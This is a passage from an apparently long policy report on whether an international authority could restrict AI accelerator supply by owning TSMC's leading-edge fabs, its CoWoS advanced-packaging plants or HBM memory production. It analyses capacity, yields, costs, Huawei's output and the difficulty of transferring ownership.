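| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea; Taylor, United States | Small, but has a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla |
| Intel | Hillsboro and Chandler, United States; Leixlip, Ireland | Mostly makes its own processors |
| SMIC | Shanghai, China | Huawei and other Chinese designers |

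The list of plants is growing. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Intel put its 18A process into mass production in Arizona in autumn 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Intel also depends on its main rival, and in April 2024 it was getting about 30% of the silicon in its own products from outside fabs.

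Estimates of how much of this capacity goes to AI vary widely, partly because they cover different chips and years. Epoch AI finds that the four big American designers of accelerators used about 10% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, and gives 12% in a separate analysis. Both figures cover 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, in a year when NVIDIA's accelerators still used the older 5-nanometre process. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, a share heading for 86%. That estimate covers only 3-nanometre wafers and probably includes chips other than accelerators that go into AI servers.

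The increase is still large when the figures are put on the same basis. Based on TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Epoch AI's wafer prices, 3-nanometre wafers made up about 44% of all 3- and 5-nanometre wafers. If 60% of the 3-nanometre wafers were for AI, AI took at least a quarter of the combined total, even if it used no 5-nanometre wafers.

AI dies nevertheless need few fabs. TSMC's largest plants, which it calls giga-fabs, can each start more than 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC has four, all in Taiwan, according to American Affairs, though they also run older processes. At the rate in the example, a giga-fab that made only Rubin dies could supply 21 million Rubins a year, slightly more than the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that existed worldwide by the count Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

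An authority could therefore print every AI die at one closely guarded site and leave the other fabs to make everything else. But a single large fab outside its control could undo a limit on AI chips. Buying TSMC alone would leave Samsung and Intel with 5 to 15% of advanced capacity, about as much as the four designers' accelerators used in 2025. NVIDIA could not move to their fabs quickly, because its engineers would have to redo much of a design for another company's process, which can take a year or more. To maintain the limit for longer than that, the authority would also need Samsung's and Intel's fabs, or a binding limit on what they print.

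### Stopping AI dies while serving everyone else

Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished. If the authority stopped making wafers and also withheld finished ones, the supply of new accelerators would run out in about that time. Stockpiles of dies would make it last longer.

The authority could also limit AI chip production to any level between none and full capacity. A line that prints 3-nanometre AI dies can print 3-nanometre phone chips with different masks. TSMC says it is also moving capacity between processes, by converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and shifting orders among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. The authority could use the same flexibility to switch AI capacity to other products.

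An authority that owned the fabs would also take on the heavy responsibility of supplying chips for products other than AI. In the second quarter of 2026, phones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue, cars 4% and small connected devices 5%. High-performance computing brought in 66%, but that category includes ordinary processors and network chips. Apple alone paid TSMC more than $23 billion in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to take 48% of the 2-nanometre output. When capacity is short, TSMC decides as a business whether Apple, a carmaker's supplier or an AI company gets the next wafer. An international authority would have to make that decision under pressure from every government with a company in the queue.

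But a limit on AI dies would shorten the queue. SemiAnalysis expected demand to push TSMC's 3-nanometre lines past 100% of their normal capacity in the second half of 2026, according to The Decoder. AI orders have been displacing others. Phone and computer makers would get more wafers under a limit, so some of the industry's largest customers might support one.

Member states might object to the cost of owning the leading-edge fabs. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, most of it on advanced processes, and AI customers are paying for much of that. A cost-efficient leading-edge giga-fab costs $20 billion to $30 billion, and its owner has to fill it with orders to recover the money. Without AI orders, other customers would pay more per wafer, member states would pay a subsidy, or new processes would arrive more slowly. An authority that wanted to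 restrain AI might accept slower progress, but only if no rival fab outside its control kept advancing at the old pace.

Customers would also want to know who sees their designs. American Affairs describes how Intel struggled to attract foundry customers because it designs chips itself. Potential customers feared that Intel would put its own wafers first and learn from their orders which products were succeeding. The authority would have no chips of its own to favour, but its member governments would have domestic companies to favour. NVIDIA would not want Chinese officials to see its design files, and Huawei would not want American officials to see its files either. The fab's staff would therefore have to keep designs secret even from the governments that appoint their superiors.

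### How much Huawei gets from SMIC

SMIC, in China, is the only large producer of AI dies that an authority could not supply or cut off, and estimates of its output vary widely. Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025, or 20% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But the American Enterprise Institute says most of that year's accelerators used dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions. That may explain why Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. His figure is plausible if it counts only chips with SMIC dies, but it is far too low for all the chips Huawei could sell.

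The American Enterprise Institute gives Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies, enough for 800,000 accelerators at two dies each. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million accelerators, which would take about 3 million dies if all of them used two. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If Huawei's shipments grew at that rate from 812,000, they would also reach about 1.5 million. The agreement between the two estimates gives them some support, but they may rest on some of the same press reports. Leftover TSMC dies could make up part of the gap between these estimates and the 800,000 accelerators that Huawei's target would allow.

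Yield is the other big unknown. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's best accelerator dies had doubled in a year to nearly 40%, while the estimate for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process is as low as 20%. Huawei's switch to smaller dies should raise the yield. In the simple model, a 40% yield on a die of 665 square millimetres implies about 58% on one of 400. A wafer would then provide around 79 working dies instead of 31, with about 50% more working silicon in total.

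With those smaller dies, SMIC would need only about 3,200 wafers a month for 1.5 million accelerators. With the larger dies and a 20% yield, it would need about 16,000. Both are well below the 45,000 a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's advanced processes. Phones compete for some of the same wafers. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since 2023. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, says production capacity is too small to meet even Chinese demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, but the cause is more likely a shortage of HBM than of logic wafers.

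Huawei is further behind in chip performance than in chip numbers. It plans a new generation of accelerators each year until 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last, and wants to link as many as 100,000 in one cluster to make up for weaker chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators to run its models. But Chinese developers still rely on NVIDIA's chips for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

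Huawei's small share of the world's computing power would grow if the authority restricted production at its own fabs. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of NVIDIA's. If the authority cut NVIDIA's output by 90%, that ratio would rise to as much as 40%. Owning the fabs without China's participation could support a loose limit on AI chips, but members would find a tight one hard to accept.

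### New fabs outside China

Other newcomers are trying to enter leading-edge production with full access to EUV tools. Rapidus, which the Japanese government and large Japanese firms set up in 2022, is building a 2-nanometre fab in Hokkaido. IBM developed the process in its research laboratories, and Rapidus sent engineers to New York State to learn it. Rapidus showed its first working transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. It has not yet shown that it can make thousands of wafers a month with good yields, and IBM has never used the process in volume production either.

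Elon Musk's Terafab project in Texas has an even shorter schedule, with a test chip planned for mid-2027 and volume production for the second half of 2028. Musk has acknowledged considerable uncertainty about those dates. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving TSMC, but its rivals have usually needed at least that long.

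If Rapidus or Terafab succeeds, a government outside the authority could own a fab able to make millions of AI dies a year. An authority that also controlled ASML could stop Rapidus and Terafab from getting ASML's tools.

### TSMC's move to Arizona

No one has transferred a leading-edge fab to an international body. TSMC's plants in Phoenix are the best evidence of how hard it is to move chip production to a new workforce in a new country.

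| Arizona fab | First announced date for production | Later plan | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | 2024 | 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | 2026 | 2028 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third (2 nm and below) | By 2030 | – | Tools due in September 2027; production possible in 2028 |

The Taiwanese press now describes the project as ahead of schedule, as in 聯合新聞網's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢*. It is ahead of the revised dates, but the second fab will still open more than a year later than TSMC first planned. When TSMC delayed the first fab in 2023, it blamed a shortage of workers skilled at installing the equipment and sent technicians from Taiwan.

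About half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Phoenix in August 2024 had come from Taiwan, The New York Times reported. TSMC had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Tainan for training. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that the head of TSMC's American business had said the plant's yield in early trials was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC has published no figures that outsiders could check, but the plant's later results make the claim believable.

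The Arizona business first made a profit in early 2025. 何 (2026) reports in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than NT$40 billion (about $1.25 billion), around 3% of TSMC's total. The article also reports a profit of just under NT$19 billion for the quarter. At Epoch AI's price for a 4-nanometre wafer, that revenue corresponds to a little over 20,000 wafers a month, close to the capacity that TSMC announced in 2020. The fab sends some AI dies back to Taiwan for packaging.

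TSMC first announced a single fab in Arizona for $12 billion, and it now plans to spend $265 billion there on a large group of fabs and packaging plants. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. With a margin of about 67%, it can afford that. The company had hoped to place 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below in Arizona, but Wei has said that this will be hard to reach because of labour shortages, air-quality rules and faster building in Taiwan.

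TSMC's Arizona fab got a leading-edge process working with a partly new workforce about four and a half years after the decision to build. TSMC had the advantage of moving a process it had already perfected. It follows a version of Intel's "copy exactly" method, in which a company gets one fab working well and then reproduces its equipment and steps in the next. If something goes wrong in Phoenix, the engineers can compare their line with one in Tainan and call the people who run it.

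TSMC kept the same managers, suppliers and shareholders when it expanded to Arizona, and the staff who moved there from Taiwan did so for their existing employer. The expansion therefore doesn't show how fabs would run under a new owner. An international authority would have the advantage of taking over working fabs without having to move them, but it could not count on the staff to stay.

### Taking title and keeping the fab working

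In October 2026, Wei said that a possible joint plant with Terafab could be owned in different ways, but that TSMC would have to operate it. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that he wanted TSMC to control production. Musk offered to sublease part of Terafab to TSMC "but nothing more than that", and neither man wanted to own a fab that the other ran.

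An authority could accept Wei's terms by taking legal ownership of TSMC's fabs and paying the company to run them. The engineers, suppliers and process recipes would stay where they are, and yields would probably hold up. But TSMC would keep most of the knowledge that makes ownership useful, and the authority would depend on a contract and inspectors to enforce its limits. It would have something close to a licence system. Owning shares can give a government even less influence. The United States took about a tenth of Intel in August 2025 without getting a board seat.

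The recipes, which are the settings for each machine at each step, are the easiest part to hand over, because a willing owner can share them. In 2014 the American foundry GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process, and within a few years its factory in New York State was making processors with it. Samsung's engineers helped, and GlobalFoundries already had an experienced workforce.

GlobalFoundries is also a rare example of advanced fabs changing owners. AMD sold its fabs to the government of Abu Dhabi in 2008, creating GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's fabs in 2015. The plants kept running, but GlobalFoundries later stopped developing processes more advanced than 12 nanometres. The cost of each new generation probably mattered more to that decision than who owned the company. Still, the example suggests that an authority could keep existing fabs running more easily than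 it could develop the next process.

A hostile takeover can go wrong much faster. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, and the Chinese unit told its staff they did not have to follow orders from the Netherlands. The Dutch head office then stopped sending wafers there, and carmakers ran short of parts. The government suspended its intervention within two months. TSMC's production is far more complicated and would probably suffer more from such a split.

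Engineers could also leave for a rival, as they could at ASML. Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of TSMC's processes before he moved to Samsung and then, in 2017, to SMIC, which was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. He was only one of many reasons for SMIC's progress, but a takeover could drive away hundreds of engineers like him. Suppliers can withdraw too. American toolmakers pulled their staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days of the United States tightening its export controls in October 2022.

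Buying TSMC would cost about $1.9 trillion, even if the company agreed to the sale. That assumes a price of 20 times annual profit, based on the roughly $23.7 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Any purchase from Samsung or Intel would add to the total. Member states could pay with long-term bonds or a share of future profits, but they would still need to agree on who bore the risk.

They would also need Taiwan's consent, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. If China agreed, Taiwan could perhaps join the arrangement as a "separate customs territory", the status under which it joined the World Trade Organization. Taiwan's government would be giving up a company that many Taiwanese see as one of the main reasons for other countries to defend the island.

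## Owning advanced packaging plants

An authority could leave TSMC its fabs and take only the plants where the company joins logic dies to HBM. Advanced packaging brought in only about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to TrendForce. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. With no spare capacity anywhere, slowing any plant would reduce accelerator output. But TSMC has expanded this capacity roughly eightfold in three years, and other firms are building their own, so the shortage may not last.

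### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

Accelerators need advanced packaging because so many wires run between their logic dies and their memory. The amount of data that can move each second is

bandwidth = number of data wires × rate per wire

NVIDIA's top graphics card for games, the RTX 5090, has 512 data wires to its memory chips, few enough to fit on an ordinary circuit board. Each wire carries 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1.8 terabytes a second. Rubin has 16,384 data wires, 2,048 for each of its eight HBM4 stacks. Each carries about 10.7 gigabits a second, which gives the 22 terabytes a second that NVIDIA states. A circuit board cannot fit that many wires into the narrow space between a logic die and its memory.

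In the original version of CoWoS, called CoWoS-S, the wires run through an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon under the dies. A fab makes interposers on a 300-millimetre wafer, printing layers of copper wiring and filling deep vertical holes with copper. The wires are roughly half a micrometre wide, more than ten times as wide as the finest line an immersion DUV tool can print, so older tools can make them.

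The packaging plant then places tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer. Solder bumps a few hundredths of a millimetre apart connect them to its wiring. The plant fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows, and adds larger bumps there. These steps are the "chip on wafer" part of the name. Next, the plant cuts the wafer into units and solders each one to a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. Finally, it attaches a lid to each unit and runs a long series of tests.

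Large silicon interposers are hard to make. CoWoS-S can hold about two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, according to TrendForce research reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*. For bigger packages TSMC uses CoWoS-L, which has fine silicon wiring only where two dies meet. Intel's rival method, EMIB, puts similar pieces of silicon into the substrate and needs no interposer.

| Method | Where the fine wiring is | Users |
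|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | In a silicon interposer under all the dies | Microsoft's Maia 200 |
| CoWoS-L | In small silicon bridges inside a cheaper interposer | NVIDIA and AMD |
| EMIB | In silicon bridges inside the substrate | Amazon, for some Trainium 3 chips from 2027 |
| EMIB-T | As in EMIB, with vertical connections through the bridges | Google, from 2027 or 2028 |

EMIB should be cheaper, but its performance depends on how densely Intel can wire the substrate. EMIB-T shortens the signal path. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main method until 2028 because it is more mature and has better yields.

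### Who has the capacity

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity in wafers. It said in 2024 that CoWoS capacity would double that year and again in 2025, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that in October 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, promised enough capacity to meet demand but gave no number.

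The wafer figures are therefore market estimates. They count the wafers on which TSMC assembles packages, not logic wafers. The table's early figures come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The later ones come from TrendForce, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

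| Year | TSMC's CoWoS wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Estimate, Nenni |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Estimate, Nenni |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Forecast, Nenni |
| 2026 | 106,000–140,000 | Estimates, Tom's Hardware and TrendForce |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 | Market expectations, Chen and Tom's Hardware |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported plan, AsiaAI.FYI |

Doubling the 2023 figure twice gives 52,000 to 64,000 wafers for 2025, a little below the forecast, so TSMC's statements and the estimates roughly agree.

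The research firm DIGITIMES expects worldwide shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports this forecast, along with expected demand of 2.165 million wafers for TSMC's CoWoS packaging that year. TSMC would therefore package about ten of these accelerators per wafer.

Accelerators would take roughly 65 to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS wafers if each wafer holds 12 to 16 of them on average. A wafer fits about 14 interposers that are each four times the area a lithography tool can expose, a plausible size for Rubin. Most of the remaining CoWoS wafers would go to server processors and network chips, or be lost to defects. By comparison, AI's share of 3- and 5-nanometre logic wafers may be as low as a quarter.

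Outside contractors do a growing part of the work. DIGITIMES expects demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level. That implies only about 7,000 wafers a month in 2026, whereas TrendForce cites an estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers of new monthly capacity at contractors. The larger figure may include contractors that do only the last steps for TSMC. Much of the growth comes from server processors (AMD's Venice and NVIDIA's Vera), which are moving to contractors because TSMC's lines are full. The contractors also have little spare capacity. ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said customers almost immediately took up the capacity his company had built over several years (Wang, 2026, *ASE sees AI demand stretching packaging capacity into 2030*).

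### Counting and stopping accelerators

An accelerator first becomes a single object at packaging, so the owner of the packaging plant can count accelerators directly. In the earlier example of 10,000 logic wafers, the plant would receive 372,000 working Rubin dies and 1,488,000 HBM stacks. It would ship about 177,000 accelerators and keep 9,300 failed ones, which would contain 18,600 dies and 74,400 stacks. The authority could check these numbers against deliveries from the fab and the memory makers, and could destroy the failed units.

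The authority could also tell accelerators from most other products on the same lines by the HBM in their packages. The server processors Venice and Vera have none. A few chips for networks and scientific computing also use HBM, but so few companies make them that the authority could check each design. Phone processors use other, cheaper packaging lines, so a limit on CoWoS would hardly affect phone buyers. It could affect server buyers if the authority closed whole lines instead of choosing what they make.

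The count has a serious gap, because dies can disappear before they reach the plant. A standard carrier of 25 wafers, which one person can lift, would hold dies for about 465 Rubins at the yields in the example. The wafers that TSMC sends from Arizona to Taiwan travel a long way between the two stages. Such a diversion can be large. Huawei is thought to have stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, and it had to combine them with HBM itself, so they could never have been counted as accelerators at TSMC's packaging plants.

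An authority that owned only the packaging plants would know how many accelerators it had packaged, but not how many had been made worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten avoid this problem by proposing to track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. To do the same, the authority would need inspectors in the fabs.

A stoppage at packaging would take effect within about ten weeks, the time between finishing a logic wafer and making a sale, though testing is becoming slower. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin accelerators could take up to seven times as long to test as Hopper accelerators, which are two generations older. Wei said testers were in short supply too.

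But if the fabs kept working during a packaging stoppage, dies would pile up, and anyone else with a packaging line could use them. DIGITIMES expects ASE to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. At ten accelerators per wafer, that is enough for almost 8 million a year, close to a third of the world forecast. ASE and Amkor would have to stop packaging server processors, and chip designers would have to adapt their products. Still, an authority that bought only TSMC's plants could not rely on a long stoppage.

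### How quickly others can build packaging lines

TSMC's expansion shows how quickly a company can open a packaging plant. In August 2024 it bought a former liquid-crystal display factory in Tainan from Innolux, a Taiwanese company. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) forecast that small-scale production would start there by the end of 2025. The plant should pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post that gives no source. If both reports are right, TSMC will have taken little more than two years to turn a display factory into a plant that can package nearly 5 million accelerators a year. Its first Arizona fab took about twice as long to reach volume production.

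Packaging tools are also easier to get than EUV machines. Chen puts their delivery times at seven to nine months or more, while ASML has a backlog worth more than a year of sales. TechSpot names two Taiwanese companies, GPTC and Scientech, as likely suppliers of the machines that clean and etch wafers for CoWoS. Several firms make the machines that place dies.

Some inputs have fewer suppliers. The Japanese company Disco dominates the market for machines that grind and cut wafers. Two other Japanese companies supply materials for substrates. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film in advanced substrates, and Nittobo makes most of the glass cloth that keeps large ones from warping. A government that controlled these supplies could restrict them to slow a new packaging line, but this would also affect production of ordinary processors, which use many of the same materials.

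Firms outside TSMC have mostly developed their own versions of CoWoS instead of copying it exactly. For its Venice server processor, AMD plans to use CoWoS-L and three contractor methods, two from the ASE group and one from Amkor. A designer can therefore qualify several packaging firms for a single chip, though Venice has no HBM and is easier to package than Rubin.

Intel is TSMC's most serious rival in packaging accelerators. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that EMIB-T was meeting its targets for yield and reliability and that Intel was preparing for customers' 2027 products. Wei said in October that he did not believe anyone but TSMC could mass-produce packages five times the size of a lithography field, and called TSMC's yield "excellent". Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports both statements. Neither company has published a yield,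 and both have an interest in sounding confident. Google's and Amazon's plans to use EMIB are better evidence that it works, because a late accelerator would cost them a great deal. But those plans are for 2027 and 2028, so Koopmanschap and Barten's view that CoWoS has no alternative at comparable scale or yield still seems right for 2026.

Huawei's output is the best evidence of China's advanced packaging capacity. American rules have kept TSMC from knowingly serving Huawei since 2020, yet Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025. Other firms must have packaged them, almost certainly in China, where JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor all offer advanced packaging. At 10 to 16 accelerators per wafer, 812,000 a year would take between 4,000 and 7,000 wafers a month, about a twentieth of TSMC's capacity. Chinese yields are not public and may be poor. But HBM limits Huawei's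 output much more than packaging does, so in the terms of the earlier model, China can do without the packaging an authority would withhold.

New packaging methods could make copying easier. TSMC plans packages 14 times the size of a lithography field by 2028, large enough for about ten logic dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce. Fewer than four square packages of that size fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, so TSMC and others are developing ways to assemble packages on large rectangular panels. AMD is due to use one such method, from the Taiwanese contractor Powertech, for some Venice processors in late 2027. Display makers have handled large panels for decades, and China has the world's biggest display industry. Packaging needs much finer wiring than a screen does, but China would start with more relevant experience than it has in EUV lithography.

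### Accelerators that avoid advanced packaging

A state with no advanced packaging could put a single large die on an ordinary substrate and surround it with graphics-card memory, as in the RTX 5090. That card has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with Rubin's 288, and about a twelfth of Rubin's memory bandwidth. Running a large model would take many such cards, and they would lose time exchanging data over slower links. Like Huawei's 950PR, such a card is better suited to processing a question than to generating the answer.

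Another option is to keep all the data on the logic die. The American company Groq did this with its first chip, which has 230 megabytes of fast memory on the die and no HBM. The chip produces output quickly, but in early 2024 Groq used 576 of them to run a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in it), while one Rubin has enough memory to hold the same model.

Cerebras, also American, goes further and makes one processor from nearly a whole wafer. The dies stay joined, so data can move between them without an interposer. Its WSE-3 processor has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, while a wafer of Rubin dies yields about 18 accelerators, which together have around 5,100 gigabytes of HBM. This comparison overstates Cerebras's disadvantage, because it can keep a model's parameters in separate memory units and stream them to the wafer during training. But the wafer-scale design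 still uses a lot of leading-edge silicon for each gigabyte it holds.

These designs would cost more for most large models, and a state that could get HBM would probably build packaging lines before it gave up on HBM. The designs matter more for the authority's count of chips, because a packaging plant's records would not include Groq chips, Cerebras wafers or graphics cards. The owner of a leading-edge fab would see any of these that the fab made.

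### Separating packaging from TSMC's fabs

TSMC already does much of its packaging in separate buildings, some of them far from its fabs. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* describes one of the largest sites, in Taibao, Chiayi county. When analysts asked whether Intel's success in packaging could lead customers to use its fabs too, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that wafers and packaging were "two different things". He welcomed Intel's help, because Intel's packaging lets TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC might therefore part with its packaging plants more willingly than with its fabs, provided the new owner kept packaging dies for TSMC's customers.

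TSMC spends 10 to 20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, masks and a few other things, which comes to at most $12.8 billion for 2026. A tenth of the $1.9 trillion price assumed for the whole company is $190 billion, but the packaging business is probably worth less than that because it has tended to earn lower margins. The authority would still need Taiwan's consent.

TSMC's outsourcing shows which parts of advanced packaging move easily to other companies. TSMC concentrates on the "chip on wafer" steps and is glad to have others do the later ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積先進封裝優勢看到2028 日月光投控、欣興、家登等沾光*, which also mentions market talk that Intel's plant in Malaysia has been helping with the later steps. TSMC is also outsourcing some of its CoWoS interposers, the silicon layer beneath the chips. GlobalFoundries, which gave up developing leading-edge processes, has agreed to make them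 in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, Tom's Hardware reports. Production should increase in the first half of 2028.

Moving the whole process takes longer. TSMC and Amkor agreed in October 2024 that Amkor would package wafers from TSMC's Arizona fabs at a new plant nearby, and Amkor expects to start production in early 2028. The move will take more than three years even with a willing owner and an experienced contractor, though much of that time goes into building the plant. An authority that took over TSMC's existing plants would not need to build anything, but it would need to keep the engineers who run the chip-on-wafer steps, where a mistake can ruin two logic dies and eight HBM stacks at once.

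The authority would also need a detailed contract with TSMC. When one company makes the dies and packages them, its engineers can trace a fault back through both stages, and the customer knows who is responsible. If the authority took over packaging, it and TSMC might blame each other for a bad batch. They would also have to share data on how each new die bends and heats up, and TSMC would be reluctant to give this data to an authority that might pass it on to Intel.

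Packaging will get harder to separate from chipmaking as TSMC stacks more logic dies. Its stacking method, SoIC, joins copper pads on two dies directly, without solder, so the surfaces have to be almost as clean and flat as in a fab. Borecraft puts SoIC capacity growth at 90% a year and says that the Chiayi site will serve Feynman, a future generation of NVIDIA accelerators. An authority that bought only the packaging plants might then be buying the last part of the chipmaking process rather than a separate business.

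For now, packaging plants are easier to take over than leading-edge fabs, but they are also easier to copy. Contractors and Intel could probably replace much of TSMC's packaging within two or three years if they could still get dies and HBM, and China already packages as many accelerators as its memory supply allows. A treaty could forbid new packaging lines, but a line inside a former display factory would give a much weaker warning of a violation than an illegal uranium mine would. Owning this stage would let the authority hold back accelerators quickly in a crisis and give it a good place to count them, but would not by itself give it lasting control over supply.

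## Owning high-bandwidth memory production

A packaging plant can finish only as many accelerators as it has HBM for, and in 2026 HBM is scarce. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix told analysts in October that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply. Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, and three firms make almost all of it. But the memory chips in each stack come from fabs that also supply phones, computers and cars, and a Chinese firm is about to start making an advanced type of HBM.

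### How memory makers build a stack

HBM begins as DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. A memory fab makes billions of these capacitors on each die. For HBM, the fab also etches thousands of deep holes into the die and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power through the finished stack of dies. They take up space, so HBM needs more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and personal computers.

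The memory maker attaches the finished wafer, which is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, to a carrier and grinds the back down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, exposing the copper connections inside. It then cuts out the dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the accelerator. TSMC makes the base die for SK Hynix's HBM4, so an authority that owned TSMC's fabs would already have some leverage over the largest HBM maker.

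The three firms do not all bond the dies in the same way. SK Hynix solders the whole stack in one heating step and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron put a film of resin between the dies and press them together with heat. With either method, one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability

yⁿ

Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites unnamed people who put HBM3E yields at around 70% for SK Hynix and 20 to 30% for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. If both figures refer to finished 12-layer stacks, each layer succeeds about 97% of the time at SK Hynix and 89% at CXMT. This fairly small difference per layer would give SK Hynix almost three times as many working stacks from the same number started.

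### Why accelerators need the bandwidth

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory. Even if the calculations took no time at all, generating a token would take at least

time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, an HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires that each carry up to 9.6 gigabits a second, for a total of about 1,230 gigabytes a second. A module of fast DDR5 has 64 data wires at 8 gigabits a second, for a total of 64 gigabytes a second.

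| Memory | Bandwidth | Least time per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight DDR5 modules | 0.51 TB/s | 137 ms | 7 |
| Eight HBM3E stacks | 9.8 TB/s | 7.1 ms | 140 |
| Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks | 22 TB/s | 3.2 ms | 314 |

HBM3E is 19 times as fast as DDR5 in this comparison, mostly because each stack has 16 times as many wires. Each wire is only 1.2 times as fast.

These are limits for one user. A real server answers many users at once and can read a parameter once for all of them, so its total output is much higher. But it also has to read each user's earlier conversation from memory, which uses more bandwidth as conversations get longer. Bandwidth matters less in training, where the accelerator applies each parameter to many tokens at a time.

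### Three makers and a shortage

The table combines the research firm Counterpoint's market shares for HBM, from Reuters, with its shares for DRAM as a whole, from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Maker | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Main plants for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | 29% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea |
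| Samsung | 33% | 38% | Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Cheonan, South Korea |
| Micron | 18% | 21% | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung, Taiwan |

The HBM shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market.

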